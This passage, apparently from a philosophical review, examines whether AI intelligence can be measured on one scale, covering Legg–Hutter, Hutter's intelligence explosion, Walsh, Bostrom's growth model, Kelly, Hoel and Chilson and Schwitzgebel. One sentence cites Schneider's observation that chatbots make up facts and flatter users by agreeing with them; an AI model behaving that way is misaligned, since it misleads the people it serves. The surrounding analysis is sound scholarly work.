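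Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, they construct an environment that repeats the events leading up to the first difference, then gives one agent full reward forever and the other none. Even AIXI does not dominate an agent that always takes the same action. An AI therefore cannot be "better than people at everything" if "everything" includes such contrived environments. This result does not affect a forecast that AI will be better at a specific list of tasks, such as programming, chip design and planning experiments.

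Defenders of the measure can say that the troublesome reference machines are contrived too. Legg and Joel Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a practical test by sampling random programs from a very simple machine. Agents that they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor modifications to the machine did not change the results qualitatively. This is encouraging, especially because it was the first machine they tried, but it was also the only one. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) acknowledges that a different machine could change most of its rankings of language models, because its programs are only tens of bits long and the length of a translator between machines therefore matters.

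Nobody has found a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller (not the philosopher Vincent Müller) to derive one from how easily machines simulate one another, but the distribution he sought does not exist. Averaging over all machines does not seem to help either. In the related problem of predicting sequences, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that such averages give the same class of weightings as single machines do, so someone still has to choose a weighting.

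### Faster minds and more intelligent minds

Hutter had already asked what his measure implies for the singularity. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), he distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level. He imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world while biological people watch from outside.

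If engineers speed up this whole world a thousandfold, the people outside see a year of its history pass in under nine hours. The inhabitants notice no change in their own world, because their thoughts and surroundings speed up together, but the world outside seems to slow down. Nobody has become more intelligent. If the engineers instead use the extra computing power to add inhabitants, each one is as limited as before. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, though Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people who make a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

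The results differ if only some things speed up. A mind that runs faster than its surroundings has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. If the surroundings speed up instead, the mind gets more information for each decision but less time to consider it.

Outsiders could at first record events and replay them slowly, but they would fall further behind. Hutter expects the simulated society to eventually look like noise to them, partly because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. He asks in what sense intelligence has exploded if the inhabitants feel nothing unusual and the outsiders see only noise. His scenario suggests an answer, because the software minds send out blueprints for better computers, and outsiders can test those computers without understanding the minds that designed them.

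Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper limit. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, and nobody can play more intelligently than by following it. Chess has one too, but finding it would take far too much computing, so programs can only get closer to it. In the real world the Legg–Hutter score has a maximum, which seems to rule out an explosion. Hutter hesitates to conclude this because people may be so far below the maximum that the rise would look like an explosion to them. He doubts that people are already close to the maximum but says he cannot rule that out.

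### The same systems on three scales

A ceiling on the score can also disappear when the units change. Hutter gives perfect chess a score of 1 and imagines programs whose score I approaches 1. If we use 1/(1 − I) as the score instead, the programs stay in the same order, but their scores grow towards infinity.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes a similar point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), noting that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. The next table shows four successive systems scored in three ways.

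| System | Score | Base-2 logarithm of the score | 1 − 1/score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Fourth | 8 | 3 | 0.875 |

The systems rank in the same order in all three columns. In the first column, each gain is twice the one before, in the second the gains are equal, and in the third they shrink as the score approaches 1. Someone who can only rank the systems cannot tell whether progress is speeding up, holding steady or slowing down.

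Hutter thinks the bounded scale is more plausible for chess, because a program that scores 0.001 more than another seems only slightly more intelligent. But he weakens this intuition by suggesting that, among agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which survives, much as split seconds decide races.

Walsh calls his point a quibble and then assumes that some reasonable scale exists. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Hutter (2018) treat it as one of his arguments against the singularity. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replies to Walsh's six other arguments but not to this one, although one of his replies depends on how intelligence is measured. Walsh had argued that if each improvement is half the size of the last, a system will never more than double its intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking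 gains can still add up without limit, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Both men need an interval scale, since they compare the sizes of improvements. Yampolskiy's series also grows too slowly to be called an explosion, taking 83 terms to pass 5 and 12,367 to pass 10.

Walsh's argument has a limit, because changing the units does not change what happens. Seismologists measure earthquakes on a logarithmic scale, on which an earthquake one magnitude higher releases about 32 times as much energy. Magnitudes 5, 6, 7 and 8 are equally spaced, but a magnitude 8 earthquake can still destroy a city. Earthquakes can also be measured by their energy, a physical quantity with its own units. It is difficult to find an equivalent quantity for intelligence.

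In *Artificiality's First Exam*, José Hernández-Orallo (2026) proposes a test that measures difficulty in bits. It asks AI systems to work out the rule behind a sequence and continue it. The difficulty is the length of the rule's shortest description plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to apply it. A language model serves as the reference machine, so familiar ideas such as "the kings and queens of England" have short descriptions. When he gave the test to twelve language models, they did worse as the difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation).

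Hernández-Orallo calls this a ratio scale, but each extra bit doubles the amount of searching needed to find the rule. A system that can solve 20-bit problems has twice the ability, in bits, of one that stops at 10, but it is equally correct to say that it can complete a search 1,024 times as long. If the bits rise steadily, the search length grows exponentially, so even a well-defined unit does not settle whether intelligence is accelerating.

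### Infinite in eighteen months

"Accelerating" is ambiguous even when everyone agrees on the unit. Thorstad distinguishes relative growth, the percentage by which a quantity changes, from absolute growth, the amount by which it changes. When a quantity grows exponentially, as in going from 1 to 2 and then to 4, its relative growth is constant but its absolute growth increases. Exponential growth therefore accelerates only in the absolute sense.

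Thorstad points out that exponential growth can be too slow for an explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty years. Most defenders of the singularity therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date.

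Bostrom models the growth rate of intelligence as optimization power, the effort that goes into improving a system, divided by recalcitrance, the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. He supposes that recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence, and that a more intelligent system contributes more effort of its own. According to Thorstad, intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

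We can reproduce these figures if people contribute 1 unit of effort and the system contributes I units:

growth rate of I = k × I × (1 + I)

The constant k is such that people's effort alone would double I every eighteen months.

| Months | Intelligence, I | Base-2 logarithm of I | I/(1 + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.79 |
| 17 | 25 | 4.7 | 0.96 |
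| 18 | Infinite | Infinite | 1.00 |

Walsh's logarithm does not prevent the score from becoming infinite, since the third column does so on the same day as the second. The last column ranks the system at every moment just as the others do, but its score only doubles in eighteen months, growing at a constant percentage rate. Recalcitrance also depends on the scale. If we measure intelligence by the logarithm of I, each further unit takes the same effort throughout, so the system never becomes easier to improve.

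Thorstad himself criticizes Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance. Bostrom cites Moore's law, supposing that the capacity of systems doubles every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. But chip makers needed about eighteen times as much research to sustain Moore's law in 2014 as in 1971. This objection is strong because research effort can be measured without settling what intelligence is.

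His other evidence is more mixed. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only linearly. For chess and Go, the survey measured performance by Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. This argument doesn't apply to weather prediction, where one can measure a forecast's error in degrees.

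### Effects with their own units

The best reply to Walsh is to define the explosion by its effects. Hutter quotes Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson argues that superhuman machines could cut the doubling time to a month or even a week. Because the doubling times shrink, this growth accelerates even on a logarithmic scale.

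Amounts of economic output add up, so a critic cannot replace the scale with just any other that keeps the same order. Two identical factories make twice as many cars as one, whereas adding a second identical mind does not double intelligence. Total output is also a composite score, because economists need prices to add cars to haircuts. But its weights come from what people pay, and an economy that doubled every month would be extraordinary under any reasonable set of prices.

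Research output can also have units. Thorstad reports that in the 1950s US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, and that by the 2000s the figure was less than one. If AI systems raised the figure back to forty and then to four hundred, medicine would change greatly, whether or not anyone could say how intelligent the systems were.

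Hutter and Legg now make forecasts of this kind themselves, in a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The report describes a "continuum of machine intelligence" with AIXI's theory at its end, but its growth figures are for effective compute, which combines cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms. These three factors grow by about 1.5, 2.5 and 3 times a year. Together that makes 11.25 times a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. They cannot tell whether capabilities will then grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between.

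One of their forecasts does not depend on the answer. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work will fall by a factor of at least four each year if current trends continue. At a factor of four, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This drop in cost could transform the economy even if the best systems never became more capable.

That possibility shows a drawback of the reply, because an explosion in output need not be an explosion in intelligence. Thorstad treats the economic forecasts as weaker claims that deserve serious consideration, and directs his criticism at the claim about intelligence. Everitt and colleagues try to link the two by arguing that the Legg–Hutter measure captures what matters for control, since the more intelligent of two agents with conflicting goals will typically get its way. But this can't hold for every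 reference machine, because the likely loser scores higher under some of them.

An extrapolation can also be unreliable even when the units are good. World population has a true zero and is fairly easy to count, and for much of the twentieth century it grew exponentially or even hyperbolically. Thorstad describes a 1960 model that extended the hyperbolic curve and predicted an infinite population by 2026, whereas the actual population is a little over eight billion.

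## Kelly's and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case for many dimensions

Vinge's forecast begins with a mind that is greater than human, so he can't leave open whether any machine is more intelligent than a person. Someone who forecasts only economic output or new drugs can. In April 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in the online magazine Backchannel that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) made a more careful case against ranking minds on a single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

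Both works combine a conceptual claim, that there is no uniquely correct way to weigh different abilities against each other, with a prediction that AI will remain worse than people at some things. The two are easy to confuse, but only the prediction rules out a machine that dominates people by matching them at every ability and beating them at some. The conceptual claim is compatible with such a machine, because dominance can be judged without weighing abilities against each other.

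### Kelly's five denials

Kelly lists five assumptions behind the belief that superhuman AI will arrive soon. He says no evidence supports any of them and answers each with a denial he calls a "heresy".

| Assumption | Kelly's denial | What the denial threatens |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already becoming smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing | Any ranking of whole minds |
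| Engineers will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like ours | People don't have general-purpose minds, and AI systems won't either | One machine that does everything people do |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | The cost of copying human thought in another material will limit it | Chalmers's route through brain simulation |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite | An explosion that never stops |
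| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | Sudden progress once superhuman minds arrive |

Kelly's last three denials would be just as strong if intelligence were a single quantity. He thinks that only something like brain tissue can think like people at the speed people do, and that the closer engineers come to real tissue, the cheaper it is to make a human being instead, which takes nine months. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy a brain, but Vinge and Kurzweil don't need machines that think exactly as people do. Kelly also asks why human intelligence could not already be at the maximum, but he gives no evidence that it is, and every ability could have a limit far above ours.

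Kelly's last denial weakens Vinge's case the most, although it has nothing to do with scales. He calls the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds back progress "thinkism." He argues that cells grow at their own pace, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Vinge expected superhuman minds to solve problems in simulation, much faster than nature can test them. Kelly replies that a simulation runs faster than the thing it models only because it leaves something out, and that scientists still have to check it against the real thing. The need for such checks slows medicine and physics but matters much less in mathematics and programming. Kelly still expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, but not overnight.

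The economist Noah Smith writes in his newsletter Noahpinion that machines smarter than people already exist, but that the world "remains much the same". If he is right, Kelly was wrong to call the idea of such machines meaningless but right that intelligence alone does not transform the world.

### Animals in no particular order

Kelly begins his case against a single dimension with a graph in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which shows intelligence rising along one line from a small animal to a genius. He compares this to loudness. If intelligence were measured on a scale like decibels, it would be easy to imagine it rising past the human level.

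Kelly thinks the graph repeats the old mistake of picturing evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. The biologist David Hillis draws living species around the rim of a disk, with their common ancestors at the centre. All of them, including bacteria and cockroaches, descend from three billion years of successful reproduction, so Kelly calls them equally evolved. That is a good argument against the ladder of evolution, but it does not apply to abilities, since cheetahs are faster than tortoises even though both have been evolving for equally long.

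Kelly offers better evidence when he challenges the reader to put eight animals, among them a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a blue whale, in the correct order of intelligence. Nobody has a test that gives this order. Zoologists test many kinds of thinking, and the animals do well on different tests. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. A defence of Kelly in The New Atlantis makes the same point about dogs, crows and chimpanzees, each of which is suited to its own way of life.

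Other lists are much easier to rank. In a summary of their paper on Schwitzgebel's blog, Chilson and Schwitzgebel say the view they oppose ranks animals by intelligence, from nematode worms up through frogs, cats and apes to humans. Many people would readily accept that order but not know where to put the octopus. We should expect this if some pairs of minds are comparable and others are not. Kelly's list therefore counts against a ranking of all minds, which Müller also denies in his objection, but it leaves open whether a given machine could rank above people.

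Kelly also says that we can't determine whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747 because we have no good measure of complexity, and that comparing minds will be difficult for the same reason. But a comparison can be meaningful without a measure. People could tell that boiling water was hotter than ice before anyone had a thermometer.

### What "smarter than humans" can still mean

In his first denial, Kelly says that intelligence is not a single dimension and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. This conclusion requires the assumption that one thing can exceed another only along a single dimension.

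*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, addresses the two halves of the sentence separately. Its author has no settled view on whether intelligence has one dimension. AI researchers have mostly built separate solutions to separate problems, but someone may one day unify them. The author bluntly rejects Kelly's claim about meaning.

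The author's example is the center fielder, a baseball player who covers the middle of the outfield and also bats. The position requires running, throwing, hitting accurately, hitting with power and distinguishing good pitches from bad ones. Every major league center fielder is far better than the author at all of these, and is therefore a better center fielder no matter how much throwing counts relative to hitting. In the same way, a machine could be more intelligent than a person by being better in every dimension of intelligence.

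A reader of the post objected that we know which skills a center fielder needs and can measure them, but can't do the same for intelligence. Anyone who forecasts dominance does need to list the abilities involved. But not knowing that list is just as much a problem for anyone who predicts that people will always be ahead on some of them.

Kelly makes that prediction in the same essay. He expects AI systems to overtake people on many separate abilities, but writes that "no one entity will do all we do better". This prediction makes sense only if the idea of a machine that does everything better makes sense, yet Kelly writes earlier as if that idea were empty. The center fielder example refutes only his claim about meaning. It doesn't refute his prediction, because major league teams select players for all the skills at once, and the example gives no reason to think that AI developers will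 manage the same.

Kelly supports his prediction with the history of machines. He points out that after two hundred years of industry, some machine can outrun, outlift or outcut any person, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything. The Industrial Revolution still transformed the world, with factories using one machine for weaving and another for lifting. If a collection of AI systems could do every kind of intellectual work better than people, it would hardly matter to Vinge or Kurzweil that no single system could.

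In *Complementary Intelligence*, the AI researcher Togelius (2026) makes the case for many dimensions geometrically, describing each kind of intelligence as a vector, an arrow with a length and a direction. Human intelligence points in one direction, and language models and older planning programs point in others. He answers the question of when AI will surpass human intelligence by saying that it did so long ago, many times, and that it never will.

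The "never" does not follow from the geometry. Suppose a person scores 5 for calculation and 5 for social judgement, and a machine scores 9 and 6. Their arrows point in different directions, but the machine is ahead on both abilities. Two arrows point the same way only if their scores are in exactly the same proportion, which we would not expect of any machine and any person. A difference in direction is therefore almost certain, and it is little evidence of which mind is better. Togelius adds that we would not want AI that has all our capabilities and is better at every one of them, "because we want to matter", which is a reason not to build it.

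### Kurzweil's answer about levels

Kelly complains that only the resources that go into AI, such as computing power, grow exponentially. He asked AI experts for evidence that intelligence itself does. They agreed they had no metric for intelligence and said it wasn't growing exponentially anyway.

Kelly also asked Kurzweil, who replied that AI improves by levels, and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in both computation and the complexity of algorithms. Because both do improve exponentially, he wrote, engineers can add levels at a steady rate. He thought AI was not many levels short of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, so his date of 2029 still looked "comfortable". Kelly considered this almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion.

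The case for many dimensions doesn't weaken Kurzweil's forecast for 2029. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he has repeatedly said that by then an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". We would check this by comparing the AI with people on one ability after another. Steady progress is enough to fulfil the forecast if few levels remain.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 is harder to defend. If, for example, each level took ten times as much computing power as the last, a billionfold increase would add nine levels. A mind nine levels above ours might change history, but nine levels would not justify calling it "a billion times more powerful." If intelligence comes in levels, Kurzweil can use the billion as a figure for computing power but not for intelligence.

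In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), a post on his blog The Technium, Kelly writes that artificial intelligence has increased very slowly, but also that there are no metrics for intelligence beyond the human kind. Without a metric, he has no more basis for calling the increase slow than for calling it fast. The computer scientist Ed Felten avoids this problem by choosing chess, where players agree on a measure. His graph, in Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018), shows chess programs' Elo ratings rising in a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. But the shape of that graph depends on the unit, because Elo ratings are logarithmic, which also undercuts Thorstad's evidence from chess.

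### Hoel's free lunch

Kelly asserts that engineers cannot optimize every dimension at once. A Swiss army knife does many jobs but none of them very well. The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel tried to give this claim a firmer basis in a July 2017 essay, later republished in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective.

Hoel contrasts two views of intelligence. The "deistic" view treats it as a single variable that runs from rocks to a godlike AI. On the evolutionary view, which he prefers, each mind adapts to a small part of the enormous range of possible problems. He asks the reader to imagine a superorganism fitter than every existing species in that species' own environment. It would have to multiply faster than bacteria, survive more than a tardigrade (a hardy microscopic animal) and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such a creature, but evolution has never produced one,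 because an adaptation that helps in one environment usually hurts in another. Hoel concludes that superintelligence is also impossible, even though we can define it.

He takes the name of his principle from the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. They proved that if an algorithm does better than average on one class of problems, it must do correspondingly worse on the rest. Suppose an agent sees three digits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict the fourth. One rule is to predict that the fourth digit will repeat the third, and another is to predict that it will differ. Each rule is right for eight of the 16 possible sequences. If every sequence is equally likely, no rule can beat guessing.

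In the real world, sequences are not equally likely. Most objects stay where they were a moment ago, so the rule that expects repetition does much better. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective pointed out that if the theorem applied directly to minds in our world, it would also show that people are no better than lizards at solving problems. Hoel foresaw this difficulty, and says he relies on a broader principle, of which the theorem is one example, rather than on the mathematics.

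The broader principle concerns trade-offs, which depend on the resources available. Suppose that any mind has 15 points to divide among calculation, memory and social judgement, and that people have 5 in each. No other mind with 15 points can dominate people, because every gain requires a loss elsewhere. A mind with 16 points can, by scoring 5, 5 and 6. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, whereas a large data centre can draw millions of times as much power. So the principle shows that a machine needs more resources to be better at everything, not that it can't get them. Hoel's reader made a similar point about speed, that machines can be far faster than people even though nothing travels faster than light.

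Trade-offs also limit a single mind more than a group of minds. In the next table, each specialist has the same 15 points as a person, and the team gives each task to the member who is best at it.

| | Calculation | Memory | Social judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First specialist | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Second specialist | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Third specialist | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Team of specialists | 9 | 9 | 9 |

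The team of specialists dominates the human, although no single specialist does. The team needs three times the resources, plus more to decide who gets which task. It will also struggle with tasks that need several abilities at once, such as working out what an offer is worth while reading the other side's mood in a negotiation. Hoel, who wrote his doctorate on how parts combine into integrated systems, stresses that large integrated systems are hard to make. He adds that no such system could perform all functions "perfectly", but neither Vinge nor Kurzweil needs perfection. A system could be worse than a specialist at every function and still outperform most people at all of them, as a decathlete does in athletics.

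Hoel has since changed part of his view. In a note added to the essay, he accepts that individual AI agents now do well at many tasks, and he expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks "true superintelligence" is impossible. This is hard to defend if "human-equivalent" means as good as people at everything. Computers have been faster than people at arithmetic since the 1940s, so a machine that matched people at everything else would already dominate them. Hoel can avoid the difficulty by defining superintelligence as he does at the start of his essay, as something that makes humans look like children or even ants. His argument then counts against the most extreme forecasts, but not against Vinge's minimal claim that minds greater than human will arrive.

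### Model X and Model Y

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use "linear model" to mean the belief that we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They find this belief in Kurzweil and Bostrom and quote both at length. Müller made a similar charge without quoting them at length.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's quotations from Kurzweil are weak evidence that he assumes a single scale of intelligence. In his 2005 book, he wrote that narrow AI performs a specific function "at human levels or better", and that it would "continue to become less narrow" as engineers combined methods. Chilson and Schwitzgebel infer that he places narrow AI below people on a single scale because it can do fewer things. But he could mean only that the range of things AI does well will grow. Once that range covers everything people can do, AI will match or exceed them at all of it, and that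 comparison doesn't require a single scale. His prediction of intelligence a billion times more powerful than ours would have been much better evidence.

They have a stronger case against Bostrom, who describes a system that starts "far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric", reaches parity with one human, then with all of humanity, and finally goes far beyond. His starting point is sound, because a system can be so limited that it scores far below humans on every reasonable metric. But their objection applies to the later stages, since an uneven system reaches parity on different metrics at different times. Still, Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", and we can check that one domain at a time.

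Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that if we cannot put intelligences in a linear order, intelligence cannot be what grows exponentially. They are right and could have gone further, because exponential growth requires meaningful ratios as well as an order. This objection applies to Kurzweil's claim of a billionfold increase in intelligence and to the strong form of the intelligence explosion. It does not apply to Kurzweil's curve for calculations per second, or to Vinge, who never says that intelligence grows exponentially.

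Their main argument is that any overall score is arbitrary. To calculate one, somebody has to divide thinking into types of task, test a system on each, and choose weights and a formula for combining the results. The formula might sharply lower a system's score for failing at something important, however well it does elsewhere. They argue that if Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, some Model Y that is about as plausible will give a very different result.

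We can test this with two simple models. Model X takes the average of three scores. Model Y multiplies them and takes the cube root, which penalizes a very low score. Both weight the three abilities equally.

| | Three scores | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Uneven system | 10, 10, 1 | 7 | 4.6 |
| System ahead on everything | 6, 7, 9 | 7.3 | 7.2 |

The uneven system scores higher than the human on Model X and lower on Model Y, even though the weights are the same. The system in the last row scores higher than the human on both, and would do so on any model in which doing better at each ability raises the overall score. But we still can't say how far ahead it is, because Model X makes it about 1.5 times as intelligent as the human, while a Model Z that averaged the squares of the scores would make it 2.2 times.

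The argument therefore refutes Kurzweil's ratio for every system, even one that is better than people at everything, but it refutes Vinge's "greater than human" only for systems that are better than people at some things and worse at others.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have another argument that could apply more widely. By general intelligence they mean using information to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. Legg and Hutter started from almost the same definition, then added weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no non-arbitrary way to list the goals and environments, let alone weight them. People cannot detect electrical fields in water, talk to dolphins by echolocation or carry out their plans in the deep sea. If such things belong on the list, people are narrow too, and no finite being will be best at everything on it.

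They describe a list limited to human tasks as anthropocentric. That is a fair criticism of a theory of intelligence in general, but such a list is appropriate for a forecast of what will happen to people. For example, an employer thinking of replacing a translator with a machine has no reason to consider whether either can detect electrical fields.

### Savants and strange minds

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she calls chatbots such as ChatGPT "savant systems" because they combine extreme abilities with significant deficits. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also make up facts and flatter users by agreeing with them.

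Schneider disputes the common expectation that AI will first become indistinguishable from a normal person on cognitive tasks and only then surpass people. She doubts that AI will ever go through a humanlike stage, because developers would have to make chatbots worse at what they already do best. A savant system might instead lose its deficits one by one and become superintelligent without ever resembling a person, in which case anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning sign would get no warning.

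Here she rejects a route to superintelligence that neither Vinge nor Kurzweil needs. She also defines a superintelligent AI as one that outsmarts humans "in every way possible", which is dominance. She leaves open whether such an AI will come. She writes that AI may always reason poorly about emotions, consciousness or morality, or that a system combining language models with symbolic reasoning may overcome every weakness.

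Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree about the route but dislike the word "savant" because it recalls a stereotype that many autistic people find offensive. They prefer to call intelligence more "familiar" or more "strange" depending on how much it works like ours. By this standard, a dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI's is stranger than either because AI has no body to feed and shares no evolutionary history with us.

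One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle. They say that on a linear model of intelligence, a single mistake that no person would make could seem to prove that the system is far below our level. They compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people are stupid. They also discuss a 2019 paper in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers which fail on doctored images are often responding consistently to features that humans cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that sceptics cannot dismiss a system because of one absurd error, nor can enthusiasts call it generally intelligent because it did well on an IQ test.

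Strangeness is a lack of similarity, so it doesn't determine rank. Two chess players of equal strength can have styles that baffle each other. A strange mind may be worse or better than ours at everything. Strange minds are also compatible with Vinge's view, since he described superhuman minds that merge, divide and change size.

### Will people keep an advantage?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's denial that machines will dominate people depends on their prediction that Schneider's "hyperintelligence" is much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual tasks. Read literally, this prediction is trivial, because Schneider counts superintelligent systems as one type of hyperintelligent system. Chilson and Schwitzgebel must mean that systems with superhuman strengths and subhuman weaknesses are more likely than systems without such weaknesses.

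Chilson and Schwitzgebel reason that people will probably continue to be better at some things because AI has a different architecture from the brain. Differences in design do produce different strengths. Aircraft, which Kelly also uses as an example of an alien way of doing something familiar, fly faster and higher than birds and carry far more, but birds can land on twigs and live on worms. The example supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction, but it also shows that an advantage may matter little, since these abilities don't help birds compete with airlines for passengers.

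A difference in design also doesn't imply that the machine's weakest ability will stay below the human level. That ability might be weak only compared with the machine's other abilities. Smith takes the opposite view from Chilson and Schwitzgebel. He grants that AI's abilities are "spiky" in different ways from ours, but thinks that the remaining human advantages disappear almost as quickly as people identify them. Princeton CITP's reply to Kelly takes a position between these, predicting that machines will gradually overtake people in more and more dimensions after a long period in which each side is better at something.

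How likely dominance seems also depends on how finely we divide intelligence. Kelly drew up a "periodic table of cognition" for The Technium with help from ChatGPT, which suggested 49 elements. But in *Three Modes of Cognition*, Kelly (2026) names only three main components of human intelligence: reasoning from knowledge, a sense of the physical world, and continuous learning. Suppose a future system has an independent 95% chance of beating people at each item on a list. It then has an 86% chance of beating them at all three items, but only an 8% chance at all 49. Real abilities are not independent, since a better training method may improve many of them together, so the system's chances on the long list are probably higher.

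The short list also shows how much Kelly's position has changed. In 2017 he called "smarter than humans" meaningless, but in February 2026 he compared AI with people on three separate dimensions. He wrote that AI's book-learning already "greatly exceeds" that of humans, that it has only some sense of the physical world, and that it lacks continuous learning, because a chatbot forgets a correction by the next conversation. AI is behind on the last two, but he does not argue that it must stay behind. He regards continuous learning as an unsolved research problem and expects a sudden jump in capabilities if someone solves it.

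A permanent human advantage would matter to Vinge's argument only if it were in an ability that technological progress requires. Continuous learning seems to be such an ability, because a researcher who forgot failed experiments would keep repeating them. But Togelius describes a partial remedy already in use, in which the software around a language model saves summaries of the model's work as text files and gives them back to the model later. Manual dexterity, another of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples, matters in a laboratory, but people could do the manual work while machines design the experiments.

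A system with uneven abilities might also be enough to start Good's process. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, observes that AI companies have turned from general intelligence towards coding and AI research. A machine that excelled at those but was mediocre elsewhere would fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction. Reed questions the further step from automated AI research to superintelligence in every domain, which is the step Chalmers's correlation premise has to support.

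Others accept that intelligence has many dimensions and still believe in an intelligence explosion. Kelly himself expects many new kinds of mind to appear suddenly, as new kinds of animals did in the Cambrian period. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, write that the explosion "is already here", in the teams that people form with AI systems and in groups of cooperating AI agents. On their account, no single mind has to be better than people at everything.

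In 2017 Hoel argued that people had greatly exaggerated the danger of superintelligence. He later described AI as a threat to the whole human species, according to EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI*, and in September 2026 he published an essay subtitled "It's time to ban smart machines making smarter machines". One can support such a ban and still believe that no mind will ever be best at everything, because a machine that makes smarter machines needs to be good at only one of the things people do.

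## What test scores of AI systems show about a single scale

How many dimensions intelligence has is partly a statistical question. AI systems that program well are usually also better than others at chemistry and law. If they weren't, we could learn little about any system from one number. Researchers now combine the results of dozens of tests into a single score. A believer in the singularity could cite such scores as evidence that a single scale exists and that machines have already passed the human level on it.

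### How to find a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single quantity, g, explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A general factor such as g is a statistical component common to scores on many different tests.

To find a general factor, a researcher gives the same tests to many people and rescales the results so that every test has the same average and spread. The researcher then calculates a correlation for each pair of tests. The correlation is 1 if the results agree perfectly, 0 if one result doesn't help predict the other, and negative if people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. Finally, the researcher finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. This sum is the first principal component, the simplest estimate of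 a general factor.

If there are k tests and every pair correlates at r, the first component accounts for this share of the variation in the scores:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If five tests don't correlate at all, a single general factor explains 20% of the variance in their scores. If every pair correlates at 0.4, it explains 52%. In people, psychologists usually find between 40% and 60%, as Krakauer explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). General factors from different sets of tests also correlate with each other above 0.95, and the general factor, called g, predicts education, performance at work and health.

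A person's g is a composite score whose weights come from the data rather than anyone's opinion. That partly answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who call every choice of weights arbitrary. But researchers still choose the tests. If they include ten vocabulary tests and one test of spatial reasoning, the score will mostly reflect vocabulary. The weights also depend on how test results correlate rather than on how important the abilities are.

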